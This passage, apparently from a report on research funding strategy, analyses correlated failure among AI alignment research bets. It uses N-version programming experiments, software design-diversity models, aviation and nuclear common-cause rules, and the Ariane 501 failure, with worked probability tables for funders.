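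Using different providers made little difference to how often models shared errors. After allowing for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies on Helm, and about 7 points more often on HuggingFace, where a shared architecture added a further 8. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so coupling may increase as models improve.

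Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because unrelated models will often choose the same wrong answer if it is especially tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrected for this by using other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. The study tested 38 models (703 pairs) on ten benchmarks, with five attempts at each question. Its score is zero when two models share wrong answers only as often as chance predicts, and has a maximum of one.

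Tieman and Markou also measured how different the models were, using separate answers to 100 open-ended prompts. A compression program can store two texts in less space if they share patterns, so the space saved indicates how similar the texts are. They adjusted this measure to remove similarities that came only from how often each character appeared. Average shared error fell by about half, from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the most different, so even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance predicts. Shared error barely varied with differences in the meaning of the answers, averaging 0.141 and 0.139 at the two extremes. The study was observational and did not test whether a team of dissimilar models performs better than a team of similar ones.

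These results matter to a portfolio whose projects use AI models as evaluators. Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others and found that each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same provider. When a grader and the model under test make the same mistake, the grader marks the wrong answer as correct, which in a research project would be a false success. Three teams that use graders from three companies might all accept a flawed technique for the same reason.

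Sharing evidence can be as harmful as sharing a model. In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) analyse panels of AI reviewers that approve an action by vote. If three of five votes are enough and three reviewers rely on the same data feed, one fault in that feed can produce an approval, even if every reviewer is a different model. Adding reviewers without raising the number of votes required does not help. Their argument is theoretical, but it applies directly to evaluators who share a test set. In *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026), He and Yu conclude that differences in model, prompt or provider may reduce shared errors, but that someone has to measure whether they do.

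None of these figures is an estimate of β for research programmes. A programme can fail because its theory is wrong, it finishes late or nobody adopts its results, and multiple-choice tests measure none of those things. The 60 per cent figure does not even show how often two graders fail together, because it covers only questions that both got wrong. If each grader errs on 10 per cent of questions, both might err on 1 per cent or on 10 per cent, and the figure could be 60 per cent either way.

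An auditor can measure shared errors among a portfolio's own evaluators by planting known flaws. Suppose two evaluators each examine the same 50 techniques, all containing a deliberate fault. Each misses ten faults, including six that both miss, whereas independent evaluators would have missed about two in common. The chance that both miss a fault is 0.12, and the exact formula for two components gives a β of about 0.56. This estimate applies only to faults like the planted ones, but it comes from the evaluators the portfolio uses.

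### Reporting a range and testing the decision

An auditor with evidence of this quality should report a range for β and say where each end comes from. In the example of the three failed projects, the uniform prior gave a range of 0.25 to 0.90, and the prior taken from pumps and valves gave 0.07 to 0.44, for a combined range of 0.07 to 0.90. If the auditor names these sources, the funder can see that the low end rests on hardware data with no known bearing on research, and can reasonably give it less weight. Someone who saw only the combined range might conclude that the audit had found nothing.

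The next step is to check whether the decision changes within the range. The table does this by giving the chance of joint failure for three bets, assuming that each has a 0.7 chance of failing, one success is enough, and all the options cost the same.

| β | No change | Add a fourth similar bet | Separate the bets | Remove the shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.359 | 0.266 | 0.343 | 0.311 |
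| 0.25 | 0.388 | 0.310 | 0.343 | 0.258 |
| 0.60 | 0.485 | 0.452 | 0.343 | 0.113 |
| 0.90 | 0.633 | 0.630 | 0.343 | 0.007 |

Removing the shared cause is the best option whenever β is above about 0.17. That includes the whole range from 0.25 to 0.90, so the funder can choose it without a better estimate. If nobody can identify the cause, the choice is between a fourth bet, which is better when β is below about 0.35, and separation, which is better above that. With the uniform prior, there is roughly a one in eight chance that β is below 0.35, so separation is the better choice unless it costs much more. With the prior from pumps and valves, β is more likely to be below 0.35, and the fourth bet looks better. A funder who takes that prior seriously should look for evidence of whether β is below 0.35 before making the grant, for example by planting flaws or coding the causes of more failed projects.

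## What different designs and separate teams buy

In these comparisons, separating the three bets always gave a 0.343 chance of joint failure, because the calculation assumed that separated bets fail independently. But a funder can give the bets to different teams in different places and still not get independence. In the 1980s, software engineers tested whether programs written by different people fail independently and found that they did not.

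Design diversity means performing the same function with different designs so that one design fault does not defeat them all. Identical programs share their defects, so in N-version programming several teams each write their own program from the same specification, the document that states what the program must do. A computer runs all the programs and accepts the majority's answer. Some engineers assumed that the programs would fail independently and so predicted very high reliability.

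### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the first large test of this assumption. Working from the same specification, 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The decision depended on 15 conditions, such as whether a set of radar points would fit inside a circle of a given radius. The students could consult any reference book but were not to discuss the project with each other.

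Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program, since a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared its 241 output values with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests, counting even one wrong value as a failure.

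Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed about seven times in 10,000 tests. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 127 times, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), but this happened 1,255 times. The count was about 100 standard deviations above the expected one (z = 100.51), and a z of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99 per cent confidence. At least four programs failed on 361 of the tests, and eight failed on two tests.

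Programs written in different places still failed on the same tests. One Virginia program failed on 323 of the million tests, and one Irvine program failed on all 323 of them. The Irvine program failed on only 936 tests in total, so if their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably have shared none.

About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing only whether the angle they formed was zero, and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' understanding of numerical analysis and geometry, not the specification.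 The students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had been hardest.

### Objections and replications

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students. They argued that the programmers were students working without a proper development method, that 200 tests were too few, that the problem was too small to allow much diversity, and that the rules for keeping programmers apart were too loose. They also said their own experiments had given different results.

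In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They wrote that the students had done their own testing before the 200 tests, which were an entry requirement. The critics had also used students, and the largest programming problem in their experiments was also tiny by industrial standards. One Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience made faults that coincided with those of a Virginia student with none.

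The reply is strongest on the claim that the UCLA group got different results. That group had counted identical faults and found few, but it had not tested whether failures coincided more often than chance would predict. Knight and Leveson had found that faults in unrelated parts of two programs could still cause failures on the same inputs. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later studied 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's, and it also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

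A better objection is that the choice of problem may have made failures coincide more often. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes an effect called error masking. Suppose a program answers "yes" if any one of several conditions is true. A mistake in one condition then changes the answer only when all the others are false. Whether they are false depends on the input, so even unrelated mistakes in two programs tend to show up on the same inputs. The anti-missile program has many such steps, and Bishop thinks it could be something of a worst case for masking. Masking alone might make some failures coincide ten or a hundred times more often than they would by chance.

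But dependence also appeared where there was little scope for masking. In the NASA experiment, voting among three programs reduced the failure rate only fourfold on average, compared with a single program. A later flight-control experiment with stricter development rules achieved a thirteenfold reduction. The specification was a frequent source of shared faults. In a German experiment on reactor protection, 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification. Acceptance testing removed most of the programmers' own mistakes but only two of the specification faults, which then made up 10 of the 18 that remained.

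Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, whereas about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. Shape of Code analysed each language separately and found 426 such inputs for Pascal and 424 each for Python and Rust, so at least 416 of the 429 inputs made two or more programs fail in every language. Ron and colleagues traced most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, which every agent had received.

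Diversity still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues took a majority vote in every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 11,844 of the 17,296 groups never failed. But the remaining groups averaged more than 400 failures each, slightly worse than the average single program. Voting worked very well when at most one member of a group had the common fault, but didn't help when two had it.

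### Why isolated teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee's 1985 model explains how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) set out the reasoning in *Modelling software design diversity*. Let x be a situation that a program may meet. The difficulty function, θ(x), is the probability that a program fails in x if we choose it at random from all the programs the development process could have produced.

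Suppose two teams work by the same process in complete isolation. In any particular situation their failures are independent, so both fail with probability θ(x)². But nobody knows which situation will come next, so we have to average θ(x)² over all of them:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

Here E[θ] is the average difficulty and Var(θ) is its variance, with each situation weighted by how often it occurs. The first term is the answer from the product rule. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every situation is equally difficult.

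For example, suppose θ is 0.01 in 90 per cent of situations and 0.5 in the other 10 per cent. The average program fails with probability 0.059, so the product rule gives 0.0035 for two. The true figure is

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.0251,

about seven times higher. If we see one program fail, there is an 85 per cent chance that the situation is a hard one. The chance that the other program has failed too is therefore about 0.43 instead of 0.059.

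Uneven difficulty differs somewhat from a common cause. The next table extends the example to more programs, any one of which is enough. Its last column uses the beta-factor model, with β chosen to match the example's result for two programs.

| Number of programs | Independent | Uneven difficulty | Beta-factor model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| 2 | 0.0035 | 0.0251 | 0.0251 |
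| 3 | 0.0002 | 0.0125 | 0.0239 |
| 5 | less than 0.0001 | 0.0031 | 0.0238 |
| 10 | less than 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0238 |

A third program barely reduces the chance of joint failure under the beta-factor model, but halves it under the uneven-difficulty model, because each new program has a 50% chance of coping with a hard situation. The two models give the same result only for situations in which θ is 1, where every program fails however many teams have tried. The chance of joint failure therefore cannot fall below the chance of meeting such a situation.

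### Methods with different weak points

Eckhardt and Lee's model describes natural diversity, which arises because teams left to themselves make different choices. A manager can also force diversity by requiring the teams to use different languages, algorithms or methods of testing. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to this case in 1989 by giving each method its own difficulty function. For methods A and B,

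P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance, Cov, is positive if situations that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. If they tend to be easy for the other, Cov is negative, and the two methods fail together less often than they would if they failed independently.

Suppose each method again has a θ of 0.5 in its hardest 10 per cent of situations and 0.01 elsewhere. The result depends on how much the methods' hardest situations overlap.

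| Share of A's hard situations that are also hard for B | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0011 |
| 10 per cent | 0.0035 |
| 50 per cent | 0.0131 |
| All | 0.0251 |

The second row matches the result for independent programs, because chance would produce a 10 per cent overlap if each method's hard situations were a random tenth of the total. With no overlap, the pair is about three times better than independent programs and 23 times better than two programs that use the same method.

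Dung and Mai's preference for less correlated techniques implies that a method can be worse by itself and still be worth pairing with a better one. In the model, if B's hard situations do not overlap with A's, an A-and-B pair matches two A programs when B fails 42 per cent of the time in ordinary situations, and does worse if B fails more often. At 42 per cent, B's overall failure probability is 0.43, more than seven times A's.

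Negative dependence occurs. Bishop reports an experiment with reactor protection programs in which one program's fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1, while a fault in the matching part of another program could only turn a correct 1 into a 0, so the two could never be wrong on the same input. But the researchers found this by examining finished programs, and Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming negative dependence in advance for a real system.

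The benefits of mixing methods also depend on needing only one success. Littlewood and Miller showed that when a system needs two working programs out of three, three different methods can be worse than one method used three times.

### From programs to research programmes

When these models are applied to a research portfolio, the situations are the ways advanced AI could turn out, and the programs are research programmes. θ(x) is then the chance that a programme using a given approach fails if AI turns out in way x. Eckhardt and Lee's model applies to separate teams using the same approach, and Littlewood and Miller's applies to teams whose approaches have different weak points.

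This example has two equally likely futures. In the first, developers keep training AI systems much as they do now, and in the second, they switch to a new kind of system. Approach A suits present methods, so a programme using it fails with probability 0.5 in the first future and 0.9 in the second. Approach B suits the new kind of system, so a programme using it fails with probability 0.9 in the first future and 0.5 in the second. Averaged over both futures, every programme has a 0.7 chance of failing. The funder can afford four programmes and needs at least one to succeed.

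| Programmes funded | Chance that all four fail |
|---|---|
| Four using A | 0.36 |
| Three using A, one using B | 0.24 |
| Two using A, two using B | 0.20 |

Four independent programmes would all fail with probability 0.24, so an even split does better than independence. Littlewood and Miller proved a general version of this result. If only one success is needed and the methods are otherwise equally good, the best plan spreads the teams as evenly as possible over all the available methods.

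Four separate teams using A are still better than one team, which would fail with probability 0.7. But if A could not work at all in the second future, the chance that all the teams fail could never fall below 0.5, and adding teams would protect the funder only against poor execution.

The funder therefore has to judge whether two approaches have different weak points, and surface differences are a poor guide. The AI agents' programs were in three languages, yet almost the same inputs caused failures in all three sets. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes separately measuring how differently programs are written, whether they fail on the same inputs, and how much reliability improves when they are combined. Most grant applications offer evidence only of the first. A reviewer could ask each applicant to describe the future in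 which their approach would be most likely to fail, and compare the answers. Two teams that use different mathematics but give the same answer belong in one component group.

In alignment research, the counterpart of the specification is the definition of the problem, which teams often take from the same few papers or from the funder's call for proposals. If that definition leaves out a way AI systems could become dangerous, every team that follows it may produce a technique with the same gap. Requiring the teams to use different methods would not fill that gap.

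### When to keep teams apart

Both models assume that the teams are completely isolated. Real teams share deadlines, test sets and corrections to the specification. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, extend the models to cover these influences and work out when removing one is certain to help.

The simplest case is two teams that work in the same way and share something that could have turned out better or worse, such as a test set. Suppose half of the available test sets are good. In some situation, a team fails with probability 0.2 if it used a good set and 0.6 if it used a bad one. Each team then has a 0.4 chance of failing. If the two share a set, both fail with probability

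½ × 0.2² + ½ × 0.6² = 0.20.

If each team draws its own influence, both fail with probability 0.4², or 0.16. Salako and Strigini prove that, for teams of this kind, replacing a shared influence with two separate draws of the same quality never makes joint failure more likely on average.

The condition about quality matters. If the manager removed the shared test set without replacing it, and each untested program failed independently with probability 0.7, both would fail with probability 0.49. A funder could make the same mistake by banning a common benchmark without paying for separate ones.

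When two teams work in different ways, making an influence vary independently between them is sure to help if the influence pushes both in the same direction. A change of deadline is an example, since less time makes failure more likely for everyone. An influence that helps one team when it hinders the other is worth keeping shared. A manager could create one by letting two teams choose their own algorithms but forbidding them to choose the same one.

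Communication between teams has mixed effects. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 airliner because isolating the teams would have restricted discussion between software and system engineers, an important way of catching mistakes in the requirements. When one team asks about an unclear passage in the requirements and the manager sends the answer to every team, all the programs may improve, but the other teams may also adopt the first team's view of the problem. Salako and Strigini have no general rule for when the benefit outweighs the harm.

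Research funders face the same choice about when to keep teams apart. If one team discovers that a benchmark is faulty, the others should hear about it at once, because not knowing would not make them more independent. Separation makes more sense while teams are choosing a theory, a method or a set of tests. A funder could ask each team to put these choices in writing before the teams meet, then let them share results freely.

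Even perfectly isolated researchers would still be influenced by what they learned before they started. Salako and Strigini point out that people who went to similar schools and read the same books may have the same blind spots, which the model represents as situations with a high θ. Reducing that risk requires recruiting people with different training, because separating people with the same training leaves θ unchanged.

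### Insurance against a bad result

A manager who commissions a system gets one result, which may be much worse than the average discussed so far. Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014), in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, treat a second version as insurance against that outcome.

If only one of two programs has to work, the pair is at least as reliable as the better program, so it falls below a required standard only if both programs do. Suppose each of two independent projects has a 0.68 chance of producing a program that meets the standard. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.32², or about 0.90. This holds even if the worse program fails every time the better one does, so the manager need not assume anything about how their faults overlap.

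Popov and colleagues reanalysed the 1986 data, and their results show that people who cite the experiment as proof that diversity is useless have misread it. The average pair with one program from each university failed together 30 times more often than independence would predict, but 64 times less often than the average single program failed. Of the 162 possible pairs, 126 never failed together. Over an unlimited number of demands, a randomly chosen program would have had a 78 per cent chance of failing at some point, and a randomly chosen pair a 22 per cent chance.

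A second project insures against the first one failing only if the two succeed or fail independently. When two research teams use the same approach, it is reasonable to assume independence for some risks, such as a leader leaving or a badly run experiment, but not for the risk that the approach cannot work, because both teams share it.

Requiring teams to use different methods also protects against choosing the wrong one. Suppose one method produces inadequate programs ten times as often as another, and nobody knows in advance which is better. Popov and colleagues compare requiring two teams to use different methods with letting each team choose freely. In the worst case, where every pair of inadequate programs makes an inadequate system, free choice is safer only if each team would pick the better method more than 76 per cent of the time.

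This argument is weaker for research, because failure is so common that the failure rates of two approaches cannot differ by a factor of ten. If the better approach fails half the time, the worse one can fail at most twice as often. Letting researchers choose freely is then better if they pick the better approach more than 59 per cent of the time, and experts might well manage that. A funder who overrules them for the sake of diversity needs a reason to think the approaches have different weak points.

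### What nobody has measured

No one has measured θ for any research approach. Even for software, Littlewood and colleagues doubted that anyone could estimate θ(x) for a new project, because that would take many independent programs for the same task. AI agents have since made it easier to produce those programs, as the 48 programs show. For an alignment approach, a funder would need to see many programmes try it and then learn how their techniques performed in each possible future, but only one of those futures will happen.

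The 0.20 for an even split between A and B is therefore an illustration, not a forecast. Dung and Mai's ratings are a crude substitute for θ that uses conditions in place of situations. Experts could use the elicitation methods described earlier to replace the crosses with probabilities. Until there is evidence that two approaches have different weak points, the auditor should assume that their failures are positively correlated.

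If one success is enough and the teams are isolated, funding one team for each approach is at least as good as tossing a coin to choose an approach and funding two teams to pursue it. A funder doesn't need to measure θ_A or θ_B to know this, because (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, so the average of θ_A × θ_B can't be greater than the midpoint between the averages of θ_A² and θ_B². A funder who can't tell which approach is better should therefore back one of each, if the costs are equal. The inequality doesn't show how much safer this makes the portfolio, and there is no gain if each future is as hard for one approach as for the other.

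## Independence requirements and other defences

A funder who backs one team for each approach may have only the teams' word that the approaches have different weak points. Aviation and nuclear regulators have a similar problem, since they can't measure how likely two designs are to share a mistake. They therefore make the designer show that the two are independent.

### The aircraft rule

Section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness regulations requires that no single failure in a large airliner's systems be catastrophic, which usually means losing the aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines a single failure to include any "set of failures that cannot be shown to be independent from each other". The loss of two hydraulic systems therefore counts as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that the two would fail independently.

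Designers must assume that each single failure will happen, however unlikely. They may leave out a failure that any experienced person would agree would not occur, but they may not use a probability calculation to make that case.

A funder who applied this rule literally would lose useful information. Three bets, each with a 0.7 chance of failing and a β of 0.5, would count as a single bet with a 0.7 chance of failing, although the chance that all three fail is 0.451. The rule works better for reporting. A funder could state how many bets the portfolio contains and how many have been shown to be independent.

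### Three searches for shared causes

Aircraft manufacturers follow ARP4761A, a guide to safety assessment that the standards body SAE International published in December 2023. AFuzion's *ARP4761A Introduction* describes three parts of its common-cause analysis:

- Zonal safety analysis covers the aircraft one area at a time, checking how engineers have installed the equipment, whether neighbouring systems interfere with each other, and what maintenance errors could do.
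- Particular risks analysis takes outside events such as fire, lightning or a bird strike, and traces everything that each could damage.
- Common-mode analysis takes each claim that two things are independent and looks for a shared fault or mistake that would make it false.

In a research portfolio, the zones would be laboratories, funders and computing clusters, and the particular risks would include a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Common-mode analysis would cover shared theories, benchmarks and models.

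A companion standard, ARP4754B, covers independence in development. Two systems have functional independence if they do different things, so that a mistake in one set of requirements is unlikely to appear in the other. Item development independence concerns how engineers build the software and electronics, and protects against mistakes in carrying out the requirements but not mistakes in the requirements themselves.

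The Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft* explains how the authorities of Brazil, Canada, the European Union and the United States interpret these ideas. Two teams' functions do not become independent just because one team receives a requirement in words and the other receives it as a diagram. Compiling the same source code with two different compilers protects against a faulty compiler but not against an error in the source code. The authorities want diversity to address a specific weakness, and reject being "different just for the sake of being different".

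They also require careful development to make mistakes less likely and a tolerant design to limit the harm from those that remain, and neither can replace the other.

### Testing an AND gate

A fault tree's AND gates show where a design relies on independence. In *Integration of Commonalities in the Paradigm of Model-Based Safety Analysis in Aerospace*, Lanzani, Uliano and Scattolini (2024) call two failures a "critical pair" if they belong to the same minimal cut set and that cut set leads to one of the most severe outcomes. Analysts examine each pair for a cause that could produce both failures.

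The Certification Management Team illustrates this with an imaginary system for controlling an aircraft's wing flaps. One dangerous outcome is that the flaps stop working and the crew get no warning, so an AND gate joins "flaps fail" and "warning fails". The system has two computer lanes. The command lane drives the flaps, and the monitor lane must approve each movement and report faults. The table gives three of the pairs under this gate.

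| Pair of failures | Possible shared cause | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The flap motor gets no command, and the cockpit display shows no warning | The same mistake in the requirements for both | Acceptable, because the two systems do different jobs and come from different suppliers |
| Command software does not release the brake, and monitor software does not report the fault | The same mistake in both programs | Acceptable, because the programs do different jobs, have separate development records and run on different processors |
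| The monitor lane does not approve the brake's release, and does not notice that the flaps are stuck | A design fault in the monitor lane's processor | Not acceptable, because both functions use that processor |

In the last row, the fault tree shows two failures, but one fault can cause both. The designers would have to change the system or add another protection. The research equivalent is a portfolio whose fault tree shows two bets as separate boxes under an AND gate, although one evaluator decides whether each has worked.

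The analysts give no probabilities for design mistakes. The authorities want this part of the analysis to be purely qualitative and acknowledge that it is inherently subjective. They set no fixed standard for passing, so the manufacturer has to document its reasoning and agree it with them early. Where full protection is impractical, the manufacturer must list and justify the remaining exposure.

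Lanzani and colleagues rank pairs by the size of the smallest cut set that contains them. If a pair forms a complete cut set, a shared cause would be a single point of failure, and the designer has to act. If the smallest cut set has four or more events, a shared cause is not immediately dangerous. This ranking is less useful for research bets, because they fail so often. Suppose each bet has a 0.7 chance of failing and two of them always fail together. The chance that every bet fails then rises from 0.49 to 0.70 in a portfolio of two, and still rises from 0.24 to 0.34 in a portfolio of four.

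They also assume that no internal fault will make one component stop working and another give wrong results. A research auditor shouldn't assume this, because a mistaken theory could leave one team with no technique and another with a technique that only seems to work.

### Ariane 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the accident to the two units that measured the rocket's position and movement. One unit was active, and the other ran alongside it as a backup with identical hardware and software.

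Both units ran a routine that converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a format that cannot hold values above 32,767. Ariane 5 had a much higher horizontal velocity early in flight than its predecessor, Ariane 4, so the number became too large. The backup unit shut itself down. The active unit did the same in the next data cycle, 72 milliseconds later, and sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which read it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

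The routine had no use after lift-off, but it kept running because of a requirement carried over from earlier Ariane rockets, where it let staff restart an interrupted countdown quickly. They had used that feature once, in 1989.

Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error, but protected only four. They left the other three unprotected because they believed the values could not get too large, which was wrong for horizontal velocity. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the units' specification. There was so much documentation that outside reviewers were unlikely to find the reasoning.

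The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found that the programme's culture was to consider only random hardware failures. Under that assumption, a fault tree with "unit 1 fails" and "unit 2 fails" under an AND gate would have looked safe, and it made sense to shut down a faulty unit and switch to the backup. But the cause was a design error, so this response shut down two units with working hardware. A common-mode analysis would have shown that a software error would stop both units.

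Software written by a second team might not have prevented the Ariane 5 failure. If that team had worked from the same specification, which omitted Ariane 5's flight path, it could have left the same variable unprotected.

Furniss reported for FlightGlobal that the units had also flown on 57 successful Ariane 4 launches, but those launches gave no evidence about Ariane 5's different flight path. The board concluded that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* calls for complete simulations before every mission, using as much real equipment as possible. Research teams that have tested their techniques only on today's models are in a similar position to the Ariane engineers, except that they can't yet simulate the future systems their techniques need to work on.

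### Digital systems in reactors

Reactor designers have the same concern about digital controls, because one software defect could disable every redundant channel. Ma and colleagues report that the NRC and Idaho National Laboratory are still studying whether operating records can be used to estimate how often this happens. Meanwhile, the NRC requires applicants to assess a plant's diversity and defence in depth.

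*Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Veil, 2023) sets out the policy that the NRC's commissioners approved in May 2023. For each common-cause failure under consideration, the applicant must show that the plant can prevent it or limit its effects, or that it contributes little to risk. If the applicant cannot show this for a significant failure, the plant must have a diverse means of doing the job. Operators must also have displays and manual controls that the same cause is unlikely to disable, unless the applicant proposes a comparably safe alternative.

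The diverse backup can be of a lower grade than the system it backs up, if it is good enough to do the job. The applicant must document why the same cause is unlikely to affect both. A funder can use the same principle to justify funding a research bet that is less promising than the others but doesn't share their main assumption.

The 2023 policy gives applicants more freedom than the 1993 policy it revised. In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation*, Dorman (2022) asked the commissioners to let applicants use risk estimates to justify their level of protection, even if that meant having no diverse automatic system. A research funder has no comparable estimates, so it has less reason to waive a requirement.

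### What should differ

Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, reviewed ways a manager can try to make two programs fail differently. They found no statistical evidence for ranking these methods, and doubted that experiments could provide it, because a method that works in one project may not work in another. They sorted the methods by the kind of mistake each mainly addresses. The right-hand column below adds research equivalents.

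| Kind of mistake | What a software manager can vary | What a research funder can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong overall design | Requirements, algorithms, the function itself | Definition of the problem, theory of how models learn |
| Errors in detailed work | Programming languages, development methods | Code, datasets, experimental methods |
| Faulty tools | Compilers, processors, operating systems | Base models, evaluation software, computing clusters |

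A difference in one row of the table usually brings benefits in the rows below it, but not in those above. Teams with different theories will tend to run different experiments and need different tools, whereas giving two teams different base models doesn't change a theory they share. Differences at the top are likely to cost more and be harder to arrange, so a funder may be tempted to buy the cheap ones at the bottom. Littlewood and Strigini would adopt any cheap measure that seems useful and has no evident drawback, but they wouldn't put much trust in a change of programming language alone. They regard keeping the development teams separate as the basic step.

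### Requirements a funder could set

A funder could turn these practices into four conditions for grants.

| Requirement | What the funder receives | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| A written independence claim for each pair of bets | A page listing the shared causes considered, which bet would survive each one, and what could still defeat both | Staff time, which grows quickly with the number of bets |
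| Evidence for the claim | Test results, or records of the models, data and advice that each team used | Extra experiments, and delay before the grant starts |
| A reviewer outside both teams | A signed judgement, with reasons | Fees, access to unpublished work, and a shortage of qualified people |
| Separate models and evaluators | Results that do not all depend on one model or one test | More computing, duplicated tests, and results that are harder to compare |

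An independence claim should name specific causes of failure. For example, a claim for AI debate and representation engineering could draw on Dung and Mai's ratings. They rate only debate as vulnerable if people can't judge the work of very capable systems, only representation engineering as vulnerable if models become deceptive early in training, and both as vulnerable if alignment training generalises badly. The shared weakness is the most useful part of the claim, because it gives the funder a cause to work on.

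Each pair of bets needs an independence claim, so the number of claims rises from three for three bets to 45 for ten. The funder can reduce the work by requiring claims only for bets under the same AND gate, and by letting one claim cover several pairs that share the same features. It can also ask for more detail where a shared cause would do more damage, as the NRC does.

The reviewer needs to be outside both teams because agreement between partners is weak evidence. Ariane's partners agreed, at several levels of contract, on which variables to protect. In a small field, an outside reviewer may have trained in the same laboratory as the applicants, so the funder should also ask where the reviewer trained.

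Separate evaluators can make it hard to tell which technique works best. One solution is to let each team develop its technique with its own tests, then put all the techniques through a common final test that no team has seen. Using models from different companies is not sufficient evidence of separation, because such models often make the same mistakes.

### A worked choice between defences

All of these measures cost money that could pay for research. Suppose a funder has three bets, each with a 0.7 chance of failing, and needs one success. β is 0.5 because all three depend on an assumption that has a 0.35 chance of being false. Nobody can remove that dependence from the current bets. Other bets avoid the assumption, but each has a 0.15 chance of success, half that of the current ones.

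| Option | Chance that every bet fails |
|---|---|
| Keep the three bets | 0.451 |
| Add a fourth similar bet | 0.405 |
| Add an independent bet with a 15 per cent chance of success | 0.384 |
| Test the assumption early, and move all three teams to independent 15 per cent bets if it is false | 0.316 |

Adding the independent bet lowers the chance of joint failure to 0.451 × 0.85, or 0.384. This is a larger reduction than a fourth similar bet would give, even though the independent bet is only half as likely to succeed. The two options would be equal if the independent bet's chance of success were about 10 per cent.

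This break-even point depends heavily on β. If β is 0.1, the independent bet needs a 26 per cent chance of success to match a fourth similar one. If β is 0.9, a chance of 0.3 per cent is enough, because a fourth similar bet adds almost nothing.

The advantage also depends on the new bet being independent. If it needs the shared assumption after all, and its overall chance of success is still 15 per cent, the chance that all the bets fail is 0.428, which is higher than with a fourth similar bet. The funder should therefore prefer the new bet only if the claim of independence is at least 53 per cent likely to be true. An outside review could change the decision if it can move the funder's confidence across that threshold.

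If the funder cannot afford a fourth team, it could replace one of the existing bets with the independent one. That would raise the chance of joint failure slightly, to 0.458. The new bet would need a 16 per cent chance of success to keep the chance of joint failure unchanged.

### How good the test has to be

The last option assumes a test that is free, immediate and always right. If the assumption is false, the three teams move, and all their new bets fail with probability 0.85³. If it is true, they continue as before, and each fails with probability 0.538. The total is

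0.35 × 0.85³ + 0.65 × 0.538³ = 0.215 + 0.101 = 0.316.

Like staggered checks on standby pumps, an early test helps by revealing a shared fault while there is still time to act. Real tests make mistakes. Let *s* be the chance that the test detects a false assumption, and *f* the chance that it wrongly rejects a true one. If all three teams move whenever the test rejects the assumption, the chance of joint failure is about

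0.451 − 0.135*s* + 0.298*f*.

| Chance of detecting a false assumption | No false alarms | 10 per cent false alarms | 20 per cent false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 0.316 | 0.346 | 0.376 |
| 80 per cent | 0.343 | 0.373 | 0.403 |
| 60 per cent | 0.370 | 0.400 | 0.430 |
| 40 per cent | 0.397 | 0.427 | 0.457 |

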